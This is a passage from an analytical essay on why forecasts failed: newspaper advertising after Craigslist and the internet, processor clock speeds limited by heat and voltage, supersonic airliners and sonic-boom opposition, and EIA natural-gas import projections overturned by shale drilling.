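Over the same years, the classified share of newspaper advertising rose from 18% to 38%. A broadcaster cannot usefully read out thousands of ads for jobs and second-hand cars, so newspapers kept that business. They survived television partly by relying more on the one kind of advertising that television could not take.

| Year | Weekday circulation (millions) | All newspaper advertising ($ billion) | Classified ($ billion) | Classified share |
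|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 53.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 1970 | 62.1 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1990 | 62.3 | 32.3 | 11.5 | 36% |
| 2000 | 55.8 | 48.7 | 19.6 | 40% |
| 2001 | 55.6 | 44.3 | 16.6 | 38% |
| 2009 | 45.7 | 27.6 | about 6 | about 22% |

Dollar figures here and below are not adjusted for inflation. Advertising figures up to 2001 come from Raff, and the 2009 classified figure comes from Poynter (2010), the website of a journalism institute. The rest come from Pew.

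### Forecasts from the end of the 1990s

Market researchers were already publishing numbers on the question in 1999, and they disagreed about the direction.

Veronis Suhler, a merchant bank that specialised in media companies, expected the internet to help older media. It forecast that advertisers' spending across all media would grow by 7.6% a year, to $215.6 billion in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Traditional Media Thriving Despite Internet*. The bank reasoned that people saved time by shopping and looking things up online, and would spend some of that time on books, television and newspapers. It had one encouraging data point, a rise of nine hours per person in time spent on traditional media between 1997 and 1998, after three years of decline. It also noted that internet companies were advertising heavily in older media.

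Jupiter Communications, an internet research firm, expected the online share of the classified advertising market to grow from 1% in 1998 to 6.4% in 2003, costing newspapers and other traditional sellers $3.2 billion, or 13% (Carlson 1999, *Nibbling on Newspapers' Bread and Butter*). The loss is about twice the online share, so Jupiter seems to have assumed that advertisements would get cheaper as they moved online.

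A Forrester Research report, covered by E-Commerce Times, made that assumption explicit. It predicted that traditional media would fall $27 billion short by 2004, with about $11 billion of the shortfall coming from lower prices, and that newspaper revenue would drop 18% in five years. Newspapers charged many times more for a job advertisement than websites did, so most of the money would disappear when the advertisement moved online.

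Newspaper advertising grew by only 1% a year from 1998 to 2003. At the 7.6% a year that Veronis Suhler forecast, it would have reached $63.4 billion, but it reached $46.2 billion. The bank's rate covered all media, so its figure for newspapers may have been lower. The internet was not the main reason for the early shortfall. Classified revenue fell by $3 billion in 2001 alone, about the loss Jupiter had expected for 2003, as the dot-com boom ended and companies cut back on hiring.

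Forrester described the mechanism correctly but got the date wrong. Newspaper advertising was 4% higher in 2004 than in 1999, and it dropped to 18% below the 1999 level in 2008, four years later than Forrester had forecast. In the meantime the optimists had good reason to feel vindicated, because advertising revenue rose every year from 2003 to 2005, when it passed the record set in 2000. Classified spending grew by 3% in the final quarter of 2005, after which the president of the newspapers' trade association said publishers were successfully making money from their online investments, according to WhatTheyThink, a printing-industry news site. Döpfner made his argument a few months later, just before advertising revenue began to fall.

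### How the bundle came apart

Newspapers sold readers news, sport and listings as one bundle, and sold advertisers access to those readers. People bought the bundle for different parts of it. In surveys from 1999 to 2001, 63% of newspaper readers regularly read the general news section, 38% the sports pages and 34% the classifieds (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021, *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*).

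Presses and delivery were expensive, and many towns had only one daily, so local employers had few other places to advertise a job. Newspapers could therefore charge far more for a classified advertisement than it cost to print. Carlson reports that classifieds were the largest source of revenue at papers selling more than 70,000 copies, at about a third of the total. Part of the profit funded reporting that would not have covered its own costs.

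A classified advertisement only has to put a seller in touch with a buyer, and the news beside it doesn't help. A website does this better because people can search it, notices appear at once, and sellers can write as much as they like. Storing another notice costs next to nothing. Craigslist, which began in 1995 as an email list among friends in San Francisco, let people post most advertisements free. Seamans and Zhu, in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (2011), cite estimates that around 2009 and 2010 it carried more than 50 million new advertisements a month and earned about $150 million a year, or roughly 25 cents per advertisement.

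Newspapers had also profited from a shortage of space. Every extra page cost money to print, so space was limited and advertisers competed for it. Web publishers can add pages without limit, and advertisers could soon reach people through search engines and thousands of other sites. Newspapers sold advertising on their own websites, but at prices so much lower that it replaced little of the lost print revenue. Print advertising revenue fell by $28.6 billion between 2003 and 2014, while newspapers' online advertising revenue rose by $2.3 billion, according to data in Pew Research Center's *Newspapers*.

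The arithmetic of a forecast makes it possible to see where the damage fell. Advertising revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = readers × advertisements per reader × price of showing one advertisement to one reader

Industry figures give the first term as circulation, but give the other two only as their product, advertising revenue per copy of weekday circulation, which was $873 for the year 2000.

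Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had extended the previous decade's trends to 2009. Weekday circulation had been falling by about 1.1% a year, and advertising revenue per copy had been rising by just over 5% a year.

| Component | Forecast for 2009 | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circulation | 50.5 million | 45.7 million | 1.11 | +0.10 |
| Advertising revenue per copy | $1,396 | $604 | 2.31 | +0.84 |
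| Advertising revenue | $70.4 billion | $27.6 billion | 2.56 | +0.94 |

Revenue per copy accounts for almost nine-tenths of the log error. Correcting it alone lowers the forecast to $30.5 billion, about 11% above the outcome. Correcting circulation alone leaves the forecast at $63.7 billion.

Revenue per copy probably fell both because newspapers carried fewer advertisements and because they charged less for each one. Seamans and Zhu found that newspapers cut their classified rates after Craigslist arrived, and that the number of classified pages fell in a sample of eleven newspapers. Nobody has published national figures that show how much of the loss came from each cause.

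On Pew's main measure, weekday circulation fell by more than half between 2009 and 2022, so the first term broke as well. The fall is about 6% if we add the digital subscribers that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* report separately. Those two papers sell nationwide, so the main measure is probably the better guide to local papers.

### Craigslist's arrival, county by county

Craigslist expanded gradually. It served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then reached 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Economists could therefore compare newspapers in counties that already had a local Craigslist site with those in counties that did not yet have one, and separate Craigslist's effect from the internet's other effects at the time.

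This works only if Craigslist did not choose its locations according to how the local newspapers were doing. Djourelova and colleagues tested this by predicting the year Craigslist entered each of more than 600 counties. Population and the number of local internet providers together explained 37% of the variation. Once they accounted for those two, the size, staffing and classified business of the local papers did not help predict the year. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, cared little about profit, and eBay, which owned a stake in the company, took it to court over this.

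Both research teams used a classified advertising manager on a newspaper's staff list as a sign that it relied heavily on classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues tested this measure on an archive of 262 newspapers. Those with such a manager printed about 35% more classified pages than similar newspapers without one.

Seamans and Zhu compared how prices changed at papers with and without a classified manager when Craigslist opened in their county. Their final estimates appear in NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. Papers that relied on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7%, raised subscription prices by 3.3%, and lost 4.4% of their circulation. Their rates for display advertisements, the larger ones printed alongside articles, fell by 3.1%. As a check, the researchers looked at papers in counties that Craigslist entered later and found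 no unusual changes in the years before it arrived.

It may seem odd that a newspaper would raise its subscription price when a free rival appeared. Seamans and Zhu explain this with a small model. A paper has *S* potential readers and a subscription price *p* between 0 and 1, and its circulation is *D* = *S*(1 − *p*). There are *m* potential classified advertisers and *n* potential display advertisers, and they differ in how much they gain from each reader who sees their notice. If the fee goes up, fewer of them buy. The most profitable fee for either group turns out to be *D*/2, and the paper's profit is then

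profit = D × (p + (m + n)/4)

Each reader is worth the subscription price plus (*m* + *n*)/4 in advertising, so a paper with many advertisers does well to sell itself cheaply and gather more readers. The best price is

p = (4 − m − n)/8

With *m* and *n* both equal to 1, the best subscription price is 0.25, and three-quarters of potential readers subscribe. If Craigslist takes half the classified advertisers, *m* drops to 0.5 and the best price rises to 0.31. Circulation then falls by about 8%, and so do the fees for both classified and display advertising, even though no display advertiser has left.

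The changes in the model match the estimates in direction but not in size. In the model, classified and display advertising rates fall by the same proportion, but at real newspapers the classified rate fell almost seven times as much as the display rate. A free competitor probably forced classified prices down directly, an effect the model leaves out.

Djourelova and colleagues measured the effects inside newspapers using yearbooks that list the staff of more than 1,500 dailies from 1995 to 2010. After Craigslist opened, the average paper listed about 1.2 fewer jobs, a cut of 6%. The cut was 14% at papers with a classified manager, while other papers hardly changed. Editors who covered politics lost their jobs more often than sports or entertainment editors did, and articles naming local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30% at the papers that depended on classifieds. Neither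 the number of pages nor the number of newspapers in a county changed.

Circulation per person then fell by about 4% at papers that relied on classifieds. Surveys show that the loss came from people with the characteristics of general-news readers, with no such pattern among people with the characteristics of classified readers. Djourelova and colleagues conclude that readers were responding to thinner news coverage rather than to the loss of the listings. This matters for forecasts that estimate advertising and readership separately, because a fall in advertising can later reduce readership. Consistent with this, *Newspapers*, a chapter in a 2011 staff report for the Federal Communications Commission, puts the national drop in the industry's yearly spending on reporting and editing at $1.6 billion between 2006 and 2009, more than a quarter.

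The teams disagree about subscription prices. Djourelova and colleagues found no increase, and point out that they had data for every year and measured each paper's reliance on classifieds before Craigslist arrived, while Seamans and Zhu measured it during the study period. The earlier measure is more reliable because a paper that loses its classified business may dismiss its classified manager. If prices did not rise, the model's prediction that papers losing advertisers will charge readers more is in doubt, and worse coverage becomes the better explanation for the lost circulation.

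### How much of the loss Craigslist can explain

Seamans and Zhu's published article, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2013), also estimates that advertisers saved $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in 2000 dollars. That is about $0.6 billion a year, or 3% of newspapers' classified revenue in 2000. By 2009, newspapers' yearly classified revenue was more than $13 billion lower than in 2000.

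Part of this gap arises because the studies compare counties, so they can detect only changes that happened at different times in different places. Monster (a national jobs site), eBay and Google's advertising became available everywhere at once. The researchers' controls for each year remove the effects of all such sites along with those of the business cycle. Those controls are right for a study of Craigslist, but they mean neither study can measure how much newspapers lost to the internet as a whole. Seamans told a reporter in *Craigslist costs US newspapers billions* (2013) that the total effect could be larger once other sites are included.

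Both studies also leave out the three big national papers, and neither runs past 2010. Seamans and Zhu note that a company with newspapers in several cities might have cut its rates in a town before Craigslist arrived, because it had learned from its papers elsewhere. The comparison would then understate Craigslist's effect.

The breakdown of classified advertising by category suggests that other sites mattered a great deal. MediaPost's *Ad Spending in Newspapers Hit $48.7 Billion in 2000* gives the breakdown for the peak year, and Poynter gives the change by 2009.

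| Category | 2000 ($ billion) | Change by 2009 | Approximate loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 8.7 | −90% | 7.8 |
| Cars | 5.0 | −74% | 3.7 |
| Property | 3.2 | −56% | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 2.7 | almost none | close to 0 |

Jobs account for well over half of the loss. Specialised sites competed hardest for these ads, such as Monster for jobs and AutoTrader for cars. The "Everything else" category, which includes the second-hand furniture and pets for which Craigslist became famous, barely changed. However, it also includes paid obituaries, which became nearly universal during the decade and may have hidden a decline in the rest. Craigslist carried job and housing notices too, so the table does not rule it out as a cause of the losses, but the figures fit poorly with the claim that one free website ruined the industry.

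### The recession, the search engines and the long decline in readers

Newspapers were losing readers long before the web. Ingram (2016) notes in *Sticking With Print Would Not Have Helped Newspapers Avoid Death* that the share of households that buy a newspaper has fallen by 1% to 2% a year since 1950, and that print circulation has fallen since 1987. This decline cannot explain the forecast's error, because a forecaster in 2000 would have known about it. The 1990s trend in the forecast above already includes it, and advertising revenue had grown for decades despite it.

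The recession is a more serious rival explanation. Advertising revenue fell by 39% between 2007 and 2009, and job advertisements fell by nearly two-thirds in 2009. Companies that aren't hiring don't advertise vacancies, in print or online. In February 2010 Poynter's analyst, Rick Edmonds, expected some of this advertising to return over the next two years.

Newspaper advertising did not recover when the economy did. In 2012, with the economy growing again, classified revenue fell by another 9% at the 15 companies that supplied a breakdown, according to PIworld's *NAA Releases Profile of American Newspaper Media Industry Revenue 2012*. Total newspaper advertising revenue was lower in 2014 than at the bottom of the recession in 2009, and by 2022 it was almost two-thirds below the 2009 level. Pew estimates the later figures from the accounts of a few listed companies, only four by 2022, but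 the estimates would have to be very far off to hide a recovery.

Car dealers were moving their advertising away from newspapers before the recession too. They spent 52.0% of their advertising budgets on newspapers in 1997 and 26.7% in 2007, according to Newsosaur (2008), a blog about the newspaper business. The property boom hid this decline, because property was the only large advertising category that kept growing after 2000. When property advertising fell by 22.6% in 2007, nothing was left to offset the losses elsewhere. So the recession probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and made it look more sudden.

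Search and social advertising are harder to discount, because they took business other than classified ads. American advertisers spent about $250 billion in both 2000 and 2009, but newspapers' share fell from 19.8% to around 10%, according to figures in the journalism site Nieman Lab. Ingram points out that Google gained about $40 billion in advertising revenue while newspapers were losing theirs. Little of that came from individuals placing classified ads. Newspapers' retail and national advertising, which doesn't include listings, fell by about a third between 2000 and 2009. In 2012 national advertising fell by 15%, faster than classified.

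### How the case does on the three tests

The trend forecast for 2009 passes the first test, since circulation was within about 11% of it. It also clearly passes the second, because correcting revenue per copy removes most of the error. The trend forecast for 2022 would fail the first test on Pew's main count of readers. If Djourelova and colleagues are right that papers lost readers because they had cut their coverage, that failure is partly a consequence of the earlier error.

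The third test is whether the mechanism was absent from the precedents, which depends on how broadly one defines the mechanism. If it is defined narrowly, as cheap online listings replacing classified advertisements, nothing in the record of radio or television resembled it, and classified revenue had grown throughout the television age. But the loss of classified advertising accounts for only a little over half of the $23.9 billion fall in print advertising between 2000 and 2009, and the recession caused some of that loss.

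A broader definition, that the internet let advertisers reach buyers without a newspaper, also covers retail and national advertising and explains most of the loss. It makes the test easier to pass, since a broad enough mechanism can include any cause, but employers, car dealers and national brands did all find a cheaper way to reach the same people. The broad mechanism was also not entirely new. Television had already drawn national brands away, and anyone who had studied the changing mix of advertising as well as the total could have seen that newspapers kept the advertising their rivals could not carry.

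On balance, forecasts of newspaper advertising revenue that extended the experience of the 1990s count as overturned, and the mechanism was the end of newspapers' hold on advertising. The error was understandable in a forecast made in 2000 but much less so in Döpfner's argument of 2006, even though newspaper revenue was then near its peak. Jupiter and Forrester had described the threat to classified advertising seven years before, others had named it even earlier, and the growth of online classified sites was easy to look up. Craigslist alone operated in more than a hundred places, and a 2005 Pew Research Center survey found that 22% of American internet users had used a classified advertising site. A few years later, about half had.

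## Three more cases: processor speed, supersonic airliners and American natural gas

New rules raised the cost of reactors, and cheaper rivals took advertising from newspapers. Three other forecasts failed for very different reasons. Around 2000, chip makers expected processor speeds that would have made the chips too hot to use. In the 1960s, American officials planned a fleet of supersonic airliners whose noise many people on the ground would not accept. In the mid-2000s, government analysts expected the United States to import far more natural gas, just as drillers were learning to extract it from rock that had rarely been worth drilling. The processor and gas forecasts each failed mainly for one reason, but the airliners had at least one serious problem besides noise that helps explain why so few were sold.

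### Processor speed

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock, and a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps a second. The chip industry published its expectations in a shared roadmap, written by more than 800 contributors, so that makers of machines, materials and design software could prepare for the same targets. The 1999 edition forecast that the fastest clocks would go from 1.25 GHz in 1999 to 10 GHz in 2011 (International Roadmap Committee 2000, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*). The 2001 edition forecast 11.5 GHz in 2010 (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). Pat Gelsinger, Intel's architecture chief, predicted 20 to 30 GHz by 2010 in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001).

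These forecasts extrapolated from a decade in which clock speeds had risen about 50-fold. Gelsinger attributes a 13-fold gain to better manufacturing and a further 4-fold gain to better design. Cautious forecasts had also proved too low. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz, but by 2000 its fastest chips ran at more than 1,000.

The roadmap's other main forecast, the number of transistors on a chip, held up well. The 2001 edition of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* forecast 773 million transistors on a mainstream processor in 2010 and 2.2 billion on a high-performance one. Intel's six-core desktop processor of that year had about 1.2 billion, and its largest server processor had about 2.3 billion. But desktop processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz, about the same as in 2004. Even IBM's fastest mainframe processor, which had elaborate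 cooling, reached only 5.2 GHz.

**Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster.** A chip turns the electricity it uses into heat. Most of that power used to go into switching transistors on and off, and the formula for it is

P = C × V² × f

Here C is capacitance, the charge the circuits must move per volt, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, its capacitance falls by the same factor and it can switch k times as fast. Each square centimetre then holds k² times as many transistors. The change in heat depends on the voltage.

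| Quantity | If voltage also falls by k | If voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

If voltage falls as transistors shrink, engineers get more and faster transistors for the same heat per square centimetre, but at constant voltage that heat is multiplied by k² at every step. A typical step multiplied each dimension by 0.7, which makes k about 1.43 and k² about 2. At constant voltage, heat per square centimetre would therefore double with each generation and be more than 30 times as high after five.

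Leakage prevented engineers from continuing to lower the voltage. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast. But some current leaks through even when the switch is off, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures for a hot chip in Borkar's *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) imply a tenfold increase in leakage for every 0.1-volt reduction in the threshold. Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research, estimated that leakage power would rise about fivefold with each generation while switching power stayed constant. At that rate, leakage that used 1% as much power as switching would overtake it within three generations.

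The roadmap's clock speeds depended on avoiding this problem. Kahng's tables for 2010 pair 11.5 GHz with a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, a threshold of only 0.02 volts, and a leakage current 300 times the 2001 level for the same width of transistor. Supply voltages actually stayed near 1 volt. At 1 volt instead of 0.6, the same circuit uses (1 ÷ 0.6)², or about 2.8 times, as much switching power at any given clock speed. To stay within the planned power, designers would have had to slow the clock by the same factor, from 11.5 GHz to about 4.1 GHz, which is close to the speed of the chips they sold. This rough check ignores leakage and the faster switching of transistors at higher voltage, but it suggests that the voltage error can account for most of the miss.

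Designers had also been raising clock speeds by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that the chip had less to do in each tick. Kahng credits this with half of the past improvement in clock speed, and says it had almost reached its practical limit. The limit helps explain why Gelsinger's figure of 20 to 30 GHz was too high, but it explains little of the error in the 2001 roadmap, whose contributors had already allowed for it. They projected that clock speeds would rise by about 1.7 times every three years from 2004, and expected faster transistors alone to provide about 1.6 times.

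Slow memory made a fast clock less useful. Gelsinger points out that the delay in reading from main memory had hardly changed while processors sped up 50-fold, so a processor waiting for one read lost enough time to carry out hundreds of instructions. More complex designs also gave only about 1.4 times the performance for twice the chip area. Both problems gave chip makers less reason to raise clock speeds, but it was heat that stopped them from building faster chips.

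Engineers had evidence of the heat problem before the 2001 roadmap. Borkar reported that some chips already on sale gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. He calculated that if existing trends in clock speed and chip size continued, a processor's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. In February 2001, Gelsinger warned that unless designs changed, chips would rival a nuclear reactor for heat by about 2010 and the sun's surface five years later, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001).

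In his conference paper of the same month, Gelsinger wrote that power consumption would become a limiting factor, yet he ended with the prediction of 20 to 30 GHz. He seems to have regarded heat as a problem engineers would solve, as they had earlier ones. He proposed, among other solutions, putting several processors on one chip, and the industry did that from the middle of the decade. This made good use of the extra transistors, but clock speeds didn't resume their rise.

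The clock-speed forecast nearly fits the definition of an overturned forecast. Its transistor counts were about right, and correcting the voltage removes most of the error. Leakage had also been minor in the years the forecasters drew on, as Borkar notes. But the forecasters had less excuse than the utilities that ordered reactors in 1966, because the chip industry's own engineers had already done the calculation.

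### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 the US government began a programme to develop a supersonic airliner, and later chose Boeing to build it. Britain and France had agreed the year before to build their own, Concorde. Accounts of the American programme usually quote an official estimate that about 500 aircraft would be sold by 1990, and usually describe that estimate as already allowing for a ban on supersonic flight over land. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

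Some of the assumptions behind these plans were correct. Air travel grew enormously, airlines bought hundreds of large long-range jets, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But only 20 Concordes were built, including prototypes and test aircraft. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for the aircraft.

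An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people below hear as a loud bang. The shock wave follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so on a flight across the country, everyone in a strip many miles wide along the whole route would hear the bang. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to opinion surveys in which people worried about the noise.

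The ban closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. For anyone who had expected supersonic jets to fly those routes, this single mechanism removed a large part of the market. The ban explains less convincingly why airlines didn't buy the aircraft for ocean crossings, where it did not apply. And if the estimate of 500 already left out flights over land, the ban can't explain why the estimate was wrong.

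A supersonic jet has to overcome much more drag than an ordinary one. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It could cross the Atlantic but not the Pacific without refuelling. Oil prices roughly quadrupled at the end of 1973, which made Concorde even more expensive to run.

Running costs seem to have mattered even before the oil shock. Pan Am and TWA, the main American airlines on the Atlantic, gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect that spring and oil prices jumped that autumn. The FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so both airlines had reason to expect it, and it may have influenced them. But Concorde could fly between New York and London even under the ban, and they still decided that the aircraft would not be profitable.

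A forecast of supersonic airliner sales depends on the number of passengers on suitable routes and the share of them who will pay for speed. The ban on supersonic flight over land reduced the number of suitable routes, and high running costs reduced the share who would pay. Lifting the ban would have opened more routes, but the aircraft would still have been expensive to fly. So this forecast was not overturned by a single mechanism, although it might have been if supersonic jets had been as cheap to run as their rivals. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of each effect, because no airline ever tried to run a supersonic service across the United States at scale.

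The government had measured the public's reaction to sonic booms well before it had to decide. In 1961 and 1962, about 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis led to about 5,000 complaints and 1,624 damage claims, according to Gizmodo. In 1964 the FAA tested eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months.

The city was a favorable place for the tests. A quarter of its jobs were in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate the city's selection (Slate 2014). Time reported during the tests that the two local newspapers had printed at least eleven editorials scolding residents for grumbling, and that the mayor had helped stop the city council from condemning the flights. Even so, the FAA received 655 complaints in the first week. By the end of the tests, after 1,253 booms, residents had made nearly 10,000 complaints of damage to buildings, mostly cracked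 plaster and broken glass (Avgeekery).

*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports a survey in which the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times each. Many said that the booms interrupted their daily lives and annoyed them, but according to NORC's summary, the overwhelming majority felt they could learn to live with them. Later accounts say that 73% could live with eight booms a day and 25% could not. Forty per cent believed that the booms had damaged their homes.

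The survey measured the right thing, but it was a mistake to treat a majority of nearly three to one as enough. An airline network would have needed the consent of every place along its routes, most of which had no aircraft factory. If a quarter of the people in a city this friendly could not accept the booms, officials should have expected strong opposition elsewhere.

On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing its ban on civil supersonic flight over land with a rule that would allow an aircraft to fly faster than sound if its boom adds less than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the ground (Daleo 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). Concorde's boom added about 2 pounds per square foot. The agency called the old rule outdated, and a White House order directs it to finish the noise standards by mid-2027. The proposal could open overland routes to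 aircraft that are quiet enough, but it does not address the cost of fuel.

### American natural gas

In December 2004 the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, forecast that the United States would depend heavily on foreign gas by 2025. Its release, *Long-Run Energy Outlook Examines Impact of Alternative Crude Oil Price Trends* (2004), projected that imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, would grow from 0.4 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) in 2003 to 6.4 Tcf in 2025. Total net imports, including pipeline gas, mostly from Canada, would reach 8.7 Tcf, more than a quarter of consumption (Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA: LNG will supply more than 20% of US gas by 2025* (2005)).

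Five years before this projection, the EIA and other forecasters had expected LNG to remain a minor source. Then the average wellhead price of gas rose from under $2 per thousand cubic feet, where it had been for most of the 1980s and 1990s, to almost $5.50 in 2004. Developers thought LNG could compete at $3.50. Companies proposed more than 50 import terminals in the United States, Canada and Mexico, with enough capacity to supply nearly all the gas the three countries used. The EIA thought it highly unlikely that all of them would be built, but it expected a lot of new construction.

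U.S. natural gas consumption in 2025 was close to the EIA's projection. Americans used an average of 92 billion cubic feet a day, according to Utility Dive, or about 33.6 Tcf over the year, 9% more than the EIA had expected. The EIA had also projected net imports, but the Department of Energy's *U.S. Natural Gas Imports and Exports Monthly* (2026) puts net exports in 2025 at 5.7 Tcf. LNG imports by ship were about 0.009 Tcf, compared with the 6.4 Tcf the EIA had projected.

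| Quantity in 2025 | Projection (Tcf) | Outcome (Tcf) | Outcome minus projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 30.7 | 33.6 | +2.9 |
| Production | 21.8 | about 39.3 | +17.5 |
| Net imports | 8.7 | −5.7 | −14.4 |

The production outcome is consumption plus net exports, ignoring changes in storage. Published figures for 2025 are higher, at 118.5 billion cubic feet a day, or about 43 Tcf a year, because they count marketed gas, which still contains liquids that processors later remove (Oil & Gas Advancement's *U.S. Hit Record Natural Gas Production in 2025, says EIA*).

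Net imports are roughly consumption minus production, so the errors add instead of multiplying, and logarithms don't work for a quantity that changes sign. Correcting production alone turns the projected 8.7 Tcf of net imports into 8.8 Tcf of net exports, within about 3 Tcf of the outcome. Correcting consumption alone raises net imports to 11.6 Tcf and makes the projection worse. Nearly all of the error came from production, which was 1.8 times what the EIA expected.

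Shale is a fine-grained rock that can hold a great deal of gas, but its pores are so poorly connected that very little flows into an ordinary vertical well. Drillers got around this by combining two older techniques. They drilled down to the shale, then turned the well sideways so that it ran through the layer for thousands of feet. Next they used hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. The sand held the cracks open so the gas could flow out.

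Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, spent much of the 1980s and 1990s learning how to fracture the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined the method with horizontal wells. Other companies took the technique to shale in Louisiana and Appalachia, and oil producers used it in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where gas comes up along with the oil. Appalachia, the Permian and the Haynesville shale on the border of Texas and Louisiana supplied 67% of American gas in 2025.

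In *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005), the EIA projected that the United States would produce 19.1 Tcf of natural gas in 2012 and have net imports of 4.9 Tcf. Production that year was about 24 Tcf, and net imports were about 1.5 Tcf. The United States became a net exporter of natural gas in 2017.

Weak demand cannot explain why gas imports fell short of the EIA's projections, because Americans used more gas than it had projected, despite the 2008 recession and the later growth of solar power. Cheap shale gas probably caused some of the extra consumption, so the EIA's small error in forecasting demand may partly result from its large error in forecasting supply.

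High prices are a more plausible explanation, but not a complete one. Higher prices normally increase supply, and they were already encouraging drilling in 2004. They probably also helped by paying for the early experiments. But when prices dropped sharply after 2008, output kept growing, which suggests that drillers had become able to produce gas at a much lower cost.

Foreign demand helps explain the size of the exports. Europe took about two-thirds of American LNG in 2025, and European buyers had been replacing Russian gas since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the United States was already a net exporter of gas by 2022, and it could export only what it produced beyond its own needs.

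**Signs in 2004.** The EIA knew about gas from difficult rock. It counted 5.9 Tcf of this "unconventional" production in 2002, close to a third of the national total, and a year before the 2004 release it had projected 9.2 Tcf by 2025 (Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA annual outlook sees higher natural gas prices*). But most of this gas came from sandstone and coal seams, and shale supplied only a few per cent of American gas. The exception was the Barnett Shale, where Texas regulators were recording a fast rise in output, but one field was weak evidence of what shale elsewhere would yield.

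The EIA also tested how much its results depended on technology. Assuming technology would improve 50% faster than in its main projection, it still projected that LNG would supply 17% of American gas in 2025, compared with 21% in the main projection and 24% with slower improvement. This range was far too narrow because the scenarios varied the pace of gradual improvement, and none included a method that would open up a new kind of rock.

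The EIA describes its projections as what might happen under stated assumptions, not as predictions. Companies still planned terminals around similar expectations, and some later spent billions of dollars converting their import sites for export. Judged as a forecast, the projection was overturned. Consumption was within 10% of the projected figure, so the error in imports came from production. Horizontal wells in fractured shale had contributed very little to the trends that the EIA extended.

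### The kinds of mechanism and the evidence for them

| Case | Kind of mechanism | Driver | Evidence when the forecast was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | A physical limit | Supply voltage and heat per square centimetre | Engineers had measured the heat and calculated where it would lead |
| Supersonic airliners | A public reaction that became law | Loudness and number of booms over inhabited land | Complaints from St. Louis, and from 1964 a large survey |
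| Natural gas imports | A new source of supply | Number and output of fractured horizontal wells | Rapid growth in one Texas field |

In all three cases somebody was already recording the driver, but some records were more useful than others. A chip engineer could use the voltage to calculate roughly when the trend would have to end. The Oklahoma City survey showed how many people objected to the booms, but not how much opposition a government would tolerate. The Barnett figures showed that fracturing worked in one place, but an analyst in 2004 who expected it to transform the whole industry would have been guessing about rock that few companies had drilled.

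## Warnings that named one mechanism in advance: those that proved right and those that did not

Other forecasters publicly based a prediction on a single mechanism, often with a figure or date that readers can now check. In 1981 Charles Komanoff predicted that new American reactors would cost roughly twice as much to build as coal plants, and they did. In the mid-1990s Bill Gates and a Californian newspaper publisher both said that the internet threatened newspapers' classified advertising. They were right, although the publisher expected the damage years before it came. Around 2010, others used similar reasoning to predict that e-books would overtake printed books and that online courses would close a large share of universities, but neither has happened.

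### Reactors against coal plants

American utilities in the 1970s mostly chose between reactors and coal plants, so forecasters compared the two. Suppose that building a coal plant adds K to the cost of each unit of electricity it will ever produce, and that fuel and upkeep add c for a coal plant and n for a reactor. A reactor that costs r times as much to build breaks even when

r × K + n = K + c, or r = 1 + (c − n) ÷ K

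*Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) puts the break-even ratio between 1.2 and 1.4, depending on the analyst's view of fuel prices and reliability. Above that ratio, a reactor's cheaper fuel would not make up for the extra cost of building it.

Government and industry forecasters relied on engineering estimation. The estimator designs a plant that meets current safety rules, counts the labour, materials and equipment it needs, multiplies by wages and prices, and adds 10–15% for surprises. This worked fairly well for coal plants, because their designs changed little during construction. But the inflation-adjusted cost of new reactors was rising by an average of 14% a year, so one year's increase could use up the allowance for the whole project, and eight years of increases would multiply the cost by 2.9.

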